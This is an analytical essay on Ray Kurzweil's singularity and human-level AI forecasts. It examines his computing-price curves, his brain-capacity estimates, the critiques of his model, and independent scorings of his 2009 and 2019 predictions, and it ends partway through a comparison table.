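# Kurzweil's Singularity and the Limits of Long-Range Technological Forecasting

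## What is a long-range forecast, and what did Kurzweil forecast?

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor and author who has worked on text recognition, speech recognition and music synthesisers, and is now a principal researcher at Google. He has published technology forecasts since the 1980s, and two of his dates have long been controversial. He expects artificial intelligence to reach the human level by 2029. Around 2045 he expects a "singularity", a period when technological change becomes so fast and deep that it breaks the continuity of human history. He reaches both dates by extending measured trends in computing, chiefly the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money can buy. Whether anyone can forecast this way depends on how far ahead technology is predictable at all.

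### The two dates

Kurzweil first gave the older date, 2029, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), as the year by which a machine would pass a Turing test. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if people who exchange text with it cannot tell it from a human being. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil takes a valid pass to mean that the machine has human-level mastery of language and commonsense reasoning. He thinks a machine able to pass would already outdo the best humans in most fields and would have to hide this, since instant answers to any mathematics problem would reveal that it was a machine. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045* reports that, in an interview about the 2024 book, he also stood by 2029 for artificial general intelligence (AGI). That term usually means AI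 that matches people across the range of intellectual tasks, though authors set different thresholds.

Six years later, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil predicted that the singularity would occur in 2045. He said the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence when he wrote the book. He also repeated the 2029 date. In the 2024 sequel, he keeps both dates and says the world is on schedule.

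His earliest forecast was much looser. In *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which he wrote in the mid-to-late 1980s, he expected machine intelligence to become indistinguishable from human intelligence some time in the first half of the twenty-first century, a fifty-year window. Kurzweil says he gathered data on information technologies during the 1990s and refined mathematical models of their growth. The added precision of his later forecasts is supposed to come from these growth trends, so it can be no more reliable than they are.

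### Four meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, as 1/x has none at x = 0. The word entered the discussion of technology through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, his friend of 25 years. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be leading to an "essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gives the remark one sentence, with no date, no mechanism and no mention of intelligent machines. Kurzweil reads it as a statement that progress is exponential, meaning that it multiplies by a constant factor in each period. But Ulam described progress only as accelerating, and many curves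 accelerate without being exponential, such as the square of the elapsed time.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism based on an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument depends on this feedback and doesn't require a trend in computer prices. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) acknowledged how little he could say about the later machines, asking "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But he thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first one within the twentieth century.

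Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued that we could not predict what would happen after a machine like Good's was built. He used the word "singularity" for this point in a magazine column in January 1983, the earliest printed use in this sense that the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry records. Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) described it as a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He thought science-fiction writers had noticed it early because their job was to extrapolate and they kept running into an opaque wall. He also thought von Neumann had still been thinking of ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered a mind smarter than ours essential to the singularity.

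Of the four senses of "singularity", Kurzweil's makes the weakest mathematical claim. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) called it the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth and added that it involves no mathematical discontinuity, because growth rates stay finite, though very large. In 2024 he again called the word a metaphor. The rupture exists from the point of view of people without technologically enhanced brains. An exponential curve has no special point at which it breaks, so anyone who wants to date the singularity has to decide how much growth is enough.

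Kurzweil also differs from Vinge on what can be said about life after the singularity. At the end of his first book, he found it hard to predict what would follow the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. By 2001 he thought human powers of abstraction were good enough to make meaningful statements about life after the singularity, much as physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. He is more cautious in his 2024 book, where he concedes that nobody can say with confidence what that life will be like.

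The singularity could happen in one of these senses and not in the others. A long, smooth rise in computation per dollar is evidence for the kind of growth Kurzweil describes. It is much weaker evidence that machines will redesign themselves in a runaway process, as Good supposed, and it has almost no bearing on whether Vinge is right that people cannot foresee what a superior mind would do. People arguing about "the singularity" can therefore disagree about different things for some time without noticing.

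### Horizons, points and probabilities

*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) defines a long-range forecast as one that looks ten or more years ahead. Luke Muehlhauser wrote the study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how far it could trust such forecasts. The forecast horizon is the time between the day someone makes a forecast and the day it concerns. Kurzweil's 2029 forecast had a horizon of thirty years when he first made it, and his 2045 forecast had one of forty. When he restated them in 2024, the horizons had shrunk to five and twenty-one years. If a machine passes the test on time, the 1999 forecast will be much more impressive than the 2024 restatement because its horizon was longer.

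A point forecast gives a single value, such as 2045 or 380 parts per million. A probability forecast assigns a probability to an outcome or spreads probability over a range of dates. Kurzweil's headline dates are point forecasts, although "by 2029" is strictly a deadline, which an earlier success would also meet. Vinge came closer to a range in 1993, when he wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he did not give a probability.

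Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?*, put Kurzweil's prediction to forecasters on the site Metaculus, and 525 of them have together put the chance at 85%. On a related question, about when an AI will first pass a long, informed and adversarial Turing test, the central forecast is May 2029, with a range from November 2026 to October 2033. That range spans almost seven years, even though the central date is less than three years away, and a forecast of "2029" alone leaves out this uncertainty.

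Forecasters state probabilities so that other people can check them. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as her probabilities imply. If she gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should happen. If only five do, she may be overconfident. But when the events are independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see five or fewer of the ten happen about 15% of the time, so judging her fairly takes many forecasts. Good's "more probable than not" forecast failed, but nobody can tell from that single failure whether his probability was a bad one.

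Even a long forecasting record is hard to judge if the predictions came without probabilities. Muehlhauser points out that having half of one's predictions come true is a good result for a forecaster who claimed 50% confidence and a poor one for a forecaster who claimed 90%. Most of the long-range forecasts he examined either gave no degree of confidence or used words like "likely", which readers interpret very differently. Good calibration isn't enough either, because anyone can achieve it by predicting a 50% chance of heads before each toss of a fair coin. The difficulty of the questions also matters.

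### Trends, events and social outcomes

Forecasts also differ in subject, and for Kurzweil's forecasts this difference matters most. He makes three kinds of claims and moves quickly between them.

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts concern a measured trend. The main one is price-performance, the computations per second that a dollar buys after adjusting for inflation. The error in such a forecast can be calculated. In 2005 Kurzweil put the doubling time for information technology at about a year, which would give a gain of roughly 260,000 times by 2023. According to his 2024 book, the actual gain in price-performance was about 11,200 times, which corresponds to a doubling every sixteen months, the figure he now uses. Growth was enormous, but it fell short of the gain implied by his 2005 rate by a factor of more than twenty.

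Other claims concern a dated event, such as a machine passing a Turing test, and much of the difficulty is in defining what would count. Turing never specified how to run his test, so when Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002 that a machine would pass by 2029, the two had to write terms. *A wager on the Turing test* (2002) provides for a committee to draw up detailed rules, with the Long Now Foundation administering the bet and the proceeds going to a charity of the winner's choice. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a machine would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person, and that none would do so by 2029.

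Few forecasters work this hard to make their predictions checkable. Muehlhauser gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a central data storage facility "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet might qualify, or the later one, depending on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Most of the forecasts he lists as precise enough to judge are about quantities that people were already measuring, such as world population, the fuel efficiency of American cars and carbon dioxide in the air. The vague forecasts he lists are mostly about inventions and their uses. A handful of illustrations proves nothing by itself, but these fit the suspicion that it is easier to make checkable forecasts about trends than about events.

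Kurzweil's remaining claims concern social outcomes, meaning how people will live. In 2005 he expected cheap table-top devices in the 2020s that would make almost any product on demand, and no distinction between human and machine after the singularity. Readers care most about these forecasts, which are also the hardest to score because they depend on laws, prices, habits and what people turn out to want. It is even uncertain whether the outcomes will be good or bad. Kurzweil expects life in 2045 to be profoundly better, but warns in the same passage that failure to handle the new technologies would put human survival in question.

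The 2029 forecast is about an event, but the 2045 forecast is harder to classify. Although Kurzweil takes the date from a trend, the growth of computing capacity, he predicts a social outcome, a "profound and disruptive transformation in human capability". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI forecasts, finds it unclear why a particular event should occur when new hardware reaches a billion times the power of all human intelligence, and why the large changes he expects in the early 2030s would not already qualify. His description of the singularity has also changed. In 2005 he identified it by progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow, and in 2024 by the merger of human brains with computing in the cloud, so someone judging the forecast in 2046 would have trouble knowing which to look for.

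### The dispute

Kurzweil agrees with his critics that nobody can reliably predict which company, design or technical standard will win, and in 2005 he gave the rival wireless standards of the day as an example. But he argues that many chaotic projects add up to smooth, predictable growth in the power of information technology. He compares this to a gas, where no one can predict the path of a single molecule, yet the laws of thermodynamics predict the properties of the whole very well. He attributes the growth to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of tools helps to build the next, so improvement speeds up.

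Critics raise several objections to long-range forecasts. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has spent decades scoring expert predictions, sees no evidence that political or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years out beyond the obvious, except by luck. Small early events may also decide which way a technology goes, and in some systems tiny differences grow until they make any forecast useless. New inventions are hard to forecast because anyone who could describe one in full would already have invented it, and the smarter-than-human minds Vinge predicted would make that problem worse.

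Computation per dollar is an aggregate of the kind the gas analogy describes. A machine passing a test before a panel of judges is a single event, and no theory predicts how people live the way thermodynamics predicts the behavior of a gas. To get from the trend to his forecasts for 2029 and 2045, Kurzweil has to show that enough computation will produce a machine that passes the test, whichever project gets there first, and that this will then change people's lives in the way he describes. Either step could fail even if the trend holds exactly.

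## How does Kurzweil get from computing trends to dates?

Kurzweil's dates start from a trend in computing speed per dollar. For his 2001 essay, he plotted how much speed $1,000 bought, after adjusting for inflation, in each of 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the value by ten, but his points curved upward. Computing speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2000. He calls this double exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and explains it with his law of accelerating returns.

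### The equations

The model in the essay has two main quantities. V is computing power, in calculations per second for a fixed sum of money, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge. He also assumes that knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to power, because better computers help engineers design the next ones. With a and b as constants:

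V = aW

dW/dt = bV

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = abW. W grows in proportion to its own size, so it grows exponentially. W is therefore proportional to e^(abt), and so is V. But this is an ordinary exponential with a fixed doubling time, and it would plot as a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

To get the bend, Kurzweil adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which he takes to be growing exponentially as well. New knowledge now depends on how many machines are running as well as on how good each one is, so it is proportional to N times V. Writing k for ab and e^(ct) for N:

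dW/dt = k e^(ct) W

The growth rate of W is now k e^(ct), which rises by a constant percentage each year. Integrating gives

W ∝ exp((k/c) e^(ct))

This is an exponential inside an exponential, as he wanted.

Kurzweil's printed solution instead gives V as a constant times (C^(at))^(bt), where a and b now stand for other constants, and he calls it a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so his expression equals C^(abt²), or exp(constant × t²). Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year rather than by a fixed percentage, as a double exponential's would, which is a much gentler acceleration. The error is only in the algebra, because his assumptions do lead to double exponential growth.

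The assumptions are more fragile. Kurzweil supposes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount to knowledge, however much people already know. If it instead adds slightly less as knowledge grows, because ideas get harder to find, then new knowledge is proportional to N times W^φ, with φ a little below 1, rather than to N times W. Knowledge then eventually grows as an ordinary exponential, at the rate c/(1 − φ), instead of a double exponential. If φ is above 1, W becomes infinite in a finite time. Double exponential growth requires φ to be exactly 1. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, a November 2026 review of the debate, reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimate that ideas are probably getting harder to find, at least in AI research.

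### The curve and the brain

For his dates Kurzweil uses a formula that he fitted to the twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For the year 2000 the inner power is 3.4, so the exponent is 6 × 3.4 − 11 = 9.4, and $1,000 buys about 2.5 billion calculations per second. For 2023 the formula gives 1.1 × 10¹⁶, and for 2049 it gives 1.4 × 10²⁶.

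Kurzweil compares these numbers with the brain's capacity, which he estimates by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections per neuron by 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for one brain, which he multiplies by ten billion people to get 2 × 10²⁶ for the human race. The curve passes the first figure late in 2023 and the second in 2049, which are the years he gives for $1,000 buying the capacity of one brain and of the human race. He predicts that one cent will buy the capacity of one brain in 2037 and of the human race in 2059.

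The formula is a true double exponential, as the model predicts, but its numbers don't fit the explanation based on spending. In the model, the growth rate of computing power rises exactly as fast as spending. In the fitted curve, that rate rises 3.4-fold in a century, or about 1.2% a year, while the spending figures in Kurzweil's 2005 book rise from $100 billion a year to $1 trillion by 2030, or nearly 10% a year. If spending drove the acceleration as the equations describe, the curve should bend far more sharply. The case for the curve is therefore its fit to a hundred years of data, and the equations add little to that.

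### How late is the hardware?

The curve's date for brain-scale computing has passed, so we can check it once we decide what counts as a calculation. Computers store numbers in a fixed number of binary digits, or bits, and a chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second when each number is half as long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, notes that the number format strongly affects performance. Kurzweil's brain estimate doesn't specify a format, but he says his figures from 2000 onward assume the simple arithmetic of neural networks, which he reckoned was at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary processor work. Short, 8-bit numbers are therefore a reasonable choice, and fairly generous to his forecast.

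Epoch AI estimates the total performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter, divided by what buyers paid for them. This rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025, or about 49% a year. Dividing by eight gives 8-bit operations. The series stops at the end of 2025, so the 2026 figure below assumes one more year of growth at the same rate. In a talk transcribed by The Singju Post, Kurzweil puts the last machine on his current chart, a Google computer, at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar, without giving a number format. The chart in his 2024 book ends in 2023.

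| Date and source | Curve, per $1,000 | Actual, per $1,000 | Year the curve reached the actual value | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, Kurzweil's chart | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 6 years |
| Early 2023, Epoch AI, 8-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 7.0 × 10¹³ | 2016 | 7 years |
| End of 2025, Epoch AI, 8-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁷ | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | 2017 | 8½ years |
| End of 2026, extrapolated, 8-bit | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 2018 | 9 years |

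With 16-bit numbers, the delay at the end of 2026 is about ten years. Correcting for inflation, however, shortens each delay by about a year, because $1,000 in 2001 was worth nearly twice as much as it is now. Epoch AI's figures somewhat overstate how much computing a dollar buys, because they use peak speeds and the price of the chip alone, whereas a working computer also needs memory, power supplies and a case. But they are averages, while Kurzweil plots the best machine available. Google's TPU v6e chip does about two and a half times better than the average at the end of 2025, though this uses Google's own purchase cost, which is lower than a market price. None of these corrections is nearly large enough to close a gap of several hundredfold.

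Computing power equivalent to a human brain's cost roughly $150,000 in 2023 by Kurzweil's figure, and costs about $77,000 at the end of 2026 by Epoch AI's. If computing power per dollar grows 49% a year, the price will fall to $1,000 around 2038.

Kurzweil has lowered his estimate of the computing power needed to match the human brain. His 2024 book puts the brain at about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and he told Science Friday that he had assumed about a trillion (10¹²) for human-level performance. By the 10¹⁴ standard, $1,000 already buys enough computing power to match a brain. The lower estimates may well be better, but hardware is behind the 2001 curve regardless of how much the brain needs. That curve projected that $1,000 of hardware would pass 10¹⁴ calculations per second in 2016.

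Computing per dollar is also falling further behind the curve, because the second exponential has not appeared. The curve has computing per dollar doubling every eleven months by 2023. Epoch AI's recent figure is 1.7 years, and its earlier *Trends in machine learning hardware* found 2.1 years for the graphics processors used in machine learning. Kurzweil's own data bend slightly at most. They imply a doubling about every twenty months from 1939 to 2005 and every sixteen months since. In 2001 he stressed that his logarithmic plot was not a straight line, but his 2024 book describes the trend as a roughly straight line on the same kind of scale, which is an ordinary exponential.

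### Why the target matters less than the slope

Kurzweil argues that his brain estimate could be wrong by orders of magnitude without moving the date much. For an ordinary exponential this is easy to check. If computing per dollar grows at a continuous rate g, the time until it reaches a target is

t = ln(target/start)/g

If the true target is a hundred times higher, the delay is ln(100)/g, or 4.6/g, where g is the continuous annual growth rate. When computing doubles every year, g is 0.69 and the delay is 6.6 years, close to the six that Kurzweil gives. The delay is the same whether the target was originally ten years away or fifty. Kurzweil is right that such a large error adds only a few years, and this is a strength of forecasting from a fast exponential.

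An error in the slope, by contrast, changes the wait proportionally, because g divides the whole expression. If growth is three quarters as fast as expected, the wait is a third longer, so longer forecasts slip by more years. Getting from the curve's value for 2000 to one brain per $1,000 takes 23 doublings. That milestone arrives in 2023 at one doubling a year, in 2031 at one every sixteen months, the rate Kurzweil now reports, and in 2040 at Epoch AI's 49% a year. The human-race milestone is 56 doublings from the same start, so the four extra months per doubling delay it by about 19 years, compared with 8 for the single brain.

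Slower growth also makes the date more sensitive to errors in the target. At 49% a year, a hundredfold error shifts the date by eleven and a half years. The growth rate itself is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% range for growth since 2023 runs from 36% to 66% a year, which spreads the date for a $1,000 brain from 2035 to 2041 even if everything else is exactly right.

### From hardware to 2029 and 2045

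Kurzweil reached the 2029 date by adding time for software development to a hardware forecast. In 2005 he used the equations to forecast that brain-scale hardware would cost $1,000 by around 2020. Based on his own judgment about neuroscience, he thought the software to match it would take about a decade longer.

Kurzweil's choice of $1,000 is also a judgment. It is a natural price for a personal computer, but a laboratory trying to build the first human-level machine can spend far more. According to figures in his 2024 book, a Google system of 2023 could carry out about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is 1,300 times his 2001 estimate for a human brain. A well-funded project therefore had the capacity years before a household could buy it on Kurzweil's curve, and the real price trend puts that date later still.

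Kurzweil arrives at 2045 by comparing the computing power the world adds each year with that of all living human brains, according to AI Impacts' reconstruction of his 2005 book. He projects that in the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world will then be spending about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second. That roughly equals all living human brains, at 10¹⁶ each. Kurzweil doesn't call this the singularity, because matching human intelligence is not yet a profound expansion of it. By the mid-2040s, he expects $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second and each year's new machines to be a billion times more powerful than all human brains, which he considers a profound enough expansion.

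So the gap between the early 2030s and 2045 comes entirely from Kurzweil's choice of a billionfold target instead of parity. The tolerance for a wrong target doesn't help much when the target is this loose, since a factor of a billion is thirty doublings. AI Impacts also points out that Kurzweil compares one year's new machines with the total stock of brains. This flaw is small because, if output doubles every year, all the machines ever built amount to only about twice the latest year's production.

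The slope is a much bigger problem. Going from 10¹⁷ in about 2032 to 10²⁶ in 2045 requires a doubling every five months. Kurzweil also gives a higher figure for the early 2030s, 10²⁰, which assumes that people use specialised chips and borrow idle computers over the internet. Starting from there, the required doubling time is eight months, about the same as the 2001 curve has for the 2040s. Both routes to 2045 require the acceleration to be real. From the level at the end of 2026, $1,000 of computing would reach 10²⁶ in about 2078 with a steady doubling every sixteen months, and in the 2090s with growth of 49% a year. Kurzweil has kept the 2045 date even though his own charts no longer show most of the acceleration that produced it.

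His earlier milestone, parity in the early 2030s, looks more plausible because spending has grown faster than he assumed. Based on Epoch AI's table of sales, the AI chips sold in 2025 can together do about 3 × 10²² 8-bit operations per second, roughly one three-thousandth of his figure of 10²⁶ for humanity. The chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 had 2.8 times the capacity of those sold in the same quarter of 2024. At that pace, annual production would reach 10²⁶ around 2033. But quarterly spending on AI chips rose by about 56% over the same year, and it would have to keep growing at that rate until it exceeded $6 trillion a year, compared with the $1 trillion for all computing in Kurzweil's calculation.

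### Does every exponential end?

Critics say computing's exponential growth will end, as it does for rabbits that reach a new continent and multiply until they run short of food. Kurzweil agrees about any single technology. Each one follows an S-curve: slow growth, then rapid growth, then a levelling off as the method approaches its limits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019.

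Kurzweil replies that when one S-curve flattens, another takes over, and together they form a continuing exponential. Computing has already moved from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and then integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional circuits to come next. He also calculates that this century's computing will not approach the limits of what matter and energy can do.

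Computing has moved to a new technology four times when the old one reached its limits, which is decent evidence that progress will continue but poor evidence about timing. The argument doesn't establish when the next technology will arrive or how fast it will improve. If it came five years late, or doubled every two years instead of every one, growth would still be exponential, but Kurzweil's dates, including 2045, would move back by decades.

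### Who chooses the milestones?

Kurzweil applies his law to all of technology, and to biological evolution before it. His evidence at this scale is a list of milestones that arrive ever closer together. The first cells took billions of years, the animal body plans of the Cambrian explosion took tens of millions of years, and the World Wide Web took a few years. But whoever draws up such a list knows the recent past in much finer detail than the remote past. A list with a separate entry for the web, but only sharp stones, fire and the wheel for tens of thousands of years, will show acceleration almost regardless of the actual pace of change.

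Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts from S-curves, gathered thirteen such lists from different sources in 2002. He concluded that an S-curve described them better than an exponential, and on his curve the pace of change had already peaked. In 2005, Kurzweil answered the charge that he had picked milestones to suit himself by plotting fifteen lists by different authors, which all show the same acceleration. This rules out that charge but does less to address the bias towards recent events, because all fifteen authors were looking back from the present.

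Some technologies haven't accelerated. Concorde, the supersonic airliner, went out of service in 2003, and no faster passenger aircraft has replaced it. Kurzweil says his law can be measured precisely only in information technologies, a sensible concession that greatly narrows the law. The objection weakens his dates less than the law itself, because the dates rest on the price of computing, which can be measured without choosing milestones.

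### Hardware is not intelligence

A computer as fast as a brain still needs the right program to do what a brain does. Kurzweil has always accepted this. In 2001 he called the hardware necessary but not sufficient, and he expected engineers to get the software mainly by scanning the brain and copying its methods. He explained why he thought this was manageable in an essay reprinted in Kurzweil (2020), part of *celebrating*, a collection for his book's fifteenth anniversary. The human genome compresses to about 23 million bytes, he reasoned, so the design of the brain can't be hopelessly complicated. His argument leaves out the chemistry that turns a genome into a brain, which a programmer would have to supply or work around.

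He also argued that knowledge of the brain was growing exponentially, with scanner resolution doubling every year. AI Impacts replies that he never measured how fast software was improving relative to hardware, so his argument gives no reason to expect the two to arrive together.

The leading AI systems came from training large neural networks on huge amounts of text and other data, with little help from brain scans. Kurzweil had described something like this in 2001 as another possible route, with computers learning to read and then reading all the world's literature. But on this route the date depends on how fast training methods improve, which his curve doesn't measure.

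Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities. He still thought computing power was perhaps the most important resource for AI research, and the two are hard to separate because researchers need computers to find better algorithms. The evaluation group METR investigated why Anthropic's progress had sped up in late 2025. Noahpinion reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed that AI's own contribution to research accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If that guess is roughly right, the feedback central to Kurzweil's model exists, but it works through software rather than the price of chips.

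In a response reprinted in the online collection *Ray Kurzweil*, Kurzweil says that the overall gain in computation is the hardware gain multiplied by the software gain. Rapid progress in software could therefore make up for hardware that is nine years late, and machines might still reach the human level by 2029. But he fitted no curve to software in 2001, and without one he can't derive a date from the combined gain.

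### Cheap computing and the demand for it

The Australian economist John Quiggin raised a different problem in *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005), a blog post on Kurzweil's book. He argued that even if computing becomes almost free, its effect on the economy depends on how much more of it people want. He posted the argument again in October 2026 as *The Singularity has been postponed*.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. With a constant elasticity ε, total spending is proportional to price^(1 − ε). Suppose the price of computing falls a thousandfold. If ε is exactly 1, people buy a thousand times as much and spend the same amount. If ε is 1.1, spending doubles, and if it is 0.9, spending halves. According to *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), the elasticity has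 been so close to 1 for decades that information technology has kept a broadly constant share of the economy. Computing has improved vastly while the economy has remained fairly ordinary.

He sees two ways this could continue. Superintelligent agents might arrive, and AI would then grow until it took over the economy. Or AI might transform a few fields, such as coding and mathematics, but change most others little, and investors would then lose most of what they have put into data centres. In November 2026 he thought the second was a little more plausible, but that no one could be sure.

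Kurzweil expects the share to rise because he expects everything to turn into information. In the anniversary collection, he says that the knowledge component of products and services will reach essentially 100% by 2030. If so, cheaper computing makes everything cheaper, and no separate, stagnant part of the economy is left for people to spend their money on. But 2030 is close, and a haircut or a house in a good location is still far from being pure information.

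A machine that could do any job would weaken Quiggin's objection, because demand for computing would then include demand for every kind of labour. He accepts this in his first scenario. His objection therefore applies most strongly to the years before such a machine exists, and to the assumption that falling prices alone will bring the economy to that point.

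## How well have Kurzweil's dated predictions done?

The 2029 date comes from *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), which also contains long lists of predictions for 2009 and 2019. Since both years have passed, readers can use the accuracy of those ten- and twenty-year predictions to help judge how far to trust Kurzweil's thirty-year one.

### His own score

Kurzweil puts his accuracy at 86%. In his essay *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The 86% covers only the 127 predictions in the first two categories. In March 2026 the Russian news agency РИА Новости was still quoting the number as his claim, in *Ученый-гений предсказал точную дату конца человечества*.

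Kurzweil calls a prediction "essentially correct" if it was late but would come true within a few years. For example, he had expected a top supercomputer to perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. When he wrote, IBM was due to start one up in 2012, and it would be nearly eight times as fast as the fastest machine then in the world. He argues that his critics say he is off by decades or centuries, so if he is off by only three years, his picture of the future was right and theirs was wrong.

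The late predictions add only 8 percentage points, though. His standard for "entirely correct" matters far more. He predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and marked this correct, citing music players worn on sleeves and a travel jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and marked this correct because he counted cameras and music players as portable computers. Another prediction was that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He rated this "essentially correct", counting the printer on the desk and adding that chips with several cores would soon make each device count as several computers.

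John Rennie, a former editor of Scientific American, had already complained about this sort of reading in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* (2010). At that point Kurzweil had published only an earlier tally, in which he scored 102 of the 108 predictions he found in the book (94%) as correct or essentially correct. Rennie thought the predictions had so many loopholes that they were close to unfalsifiable. Kurzweil says he took up forecasting because most inventions fail through bad timing. An error of three years is serious in a forecast used to time a product, and Rennie pointed out that a business that had planned around Kurzweil's dates for self-driving cars or live speech translation could be in trouble.

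### What outside raters found

Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had volunteers score Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. His results appeared in *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) and, with more detail on the method, in Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. He split the predictions into 172 statements and gave nine volunteers a randomised order for rating them as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. Of their 531 assessments, 27% were "true" and 15% "weakly true", a combined 42%, while 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group of volunteers, recruited through a site called Youtopia, was harsher, with 30% of assessments "true" or "weakly true" and 57% "false" or "weakly false". Armstrong gave that group less weight because its work was neither blinded nor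 randomised.

Outsiders scored Kurzweil at 42%, while he scored himself at 86%. Armstrong thought 42% was impressive for ten-year predictions, many of them quite specific, but considered the self-assessment very poor. He concluded that people should pay more attention to Kurzweil's model of computing trends than to his personal judgement, since a forecaster who scores himself so much higher than others do isn't learning much from his mistakes.

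### Why the scores are so far apart

Leniency about dates can't explain much of the gap. Armstrong's raters also accepted anything that had come true by 2011, and counting all 12 of Kurzweil's late predictions as wrong would still leave him with 78%.

How someone divides a text into claims matters more. Kurzweil first counted 108 predictions and later 147 in the same book, and Armstrong counted 172. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, one rater gave the example of Kurzweil's prediction that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be mostly conventional. The rater marked the part about intelligent roads false and the part about conventional roads true. The prediction is a miss if counted as one claim, but scores 50% if counted as two. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score when several statements depend on one technology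 that never arrives. Still, even if Kurzweil was right about all 127 of his successes and all 25 of Armstrong's extra statements were false, his score would be 127 out of 172, or 74%, which is far above 42%.

Most of the disagreement must therefore come from how people read the words and what they believe about the world. Kurzweil seems to use "common", for example, for anything that people can buy, while most readers take it to mean something they would expect to see. Armstrong told his raters that a prediction had to be useful to someone in 1999 who was planning for the future, which rules out readings that only make sense in hindsight. Some raters may also not have known how far a technology had spread, which would bias them against Kurzweil. Nobody has tested this by showing raters his evidence and seeing whether they change their minds.

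Even an agreed score would be hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Kurzweil often gets credit for predicting, in a 1990 book, that people would use networked computers for everyday tasks, but IEEE Spectrum points out that by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat to strangers. His prediction in the same book that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998 was specific and risky, and it came true in 1997. A fair baseline would be a survey asking other informed people in 1990 or 1999 which of his predictions they believed, but none of these scores includes one.

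### The predictions for 2019

In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with the 1999 book's predictions for 2019. He divided them into 105 statements, and 34 volunteers made 3,078 judgements on the same five-point scale. Twenty-four of the volunteers rated every statement. He asked everyone to judge the statements against the world as it was in 2019, because the pandemic had temporarily changed a good deal by the time they scored them.

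The results were much worse. About 12% of the judgements were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% undecided and 15% "weakly false". Just over half were "false".

| Scorer | Target year | Statements | True or nearly | Undecided or partial | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's earlier count | 2009 | 108 | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong and colleagues, nine raters | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 11% | 46% |
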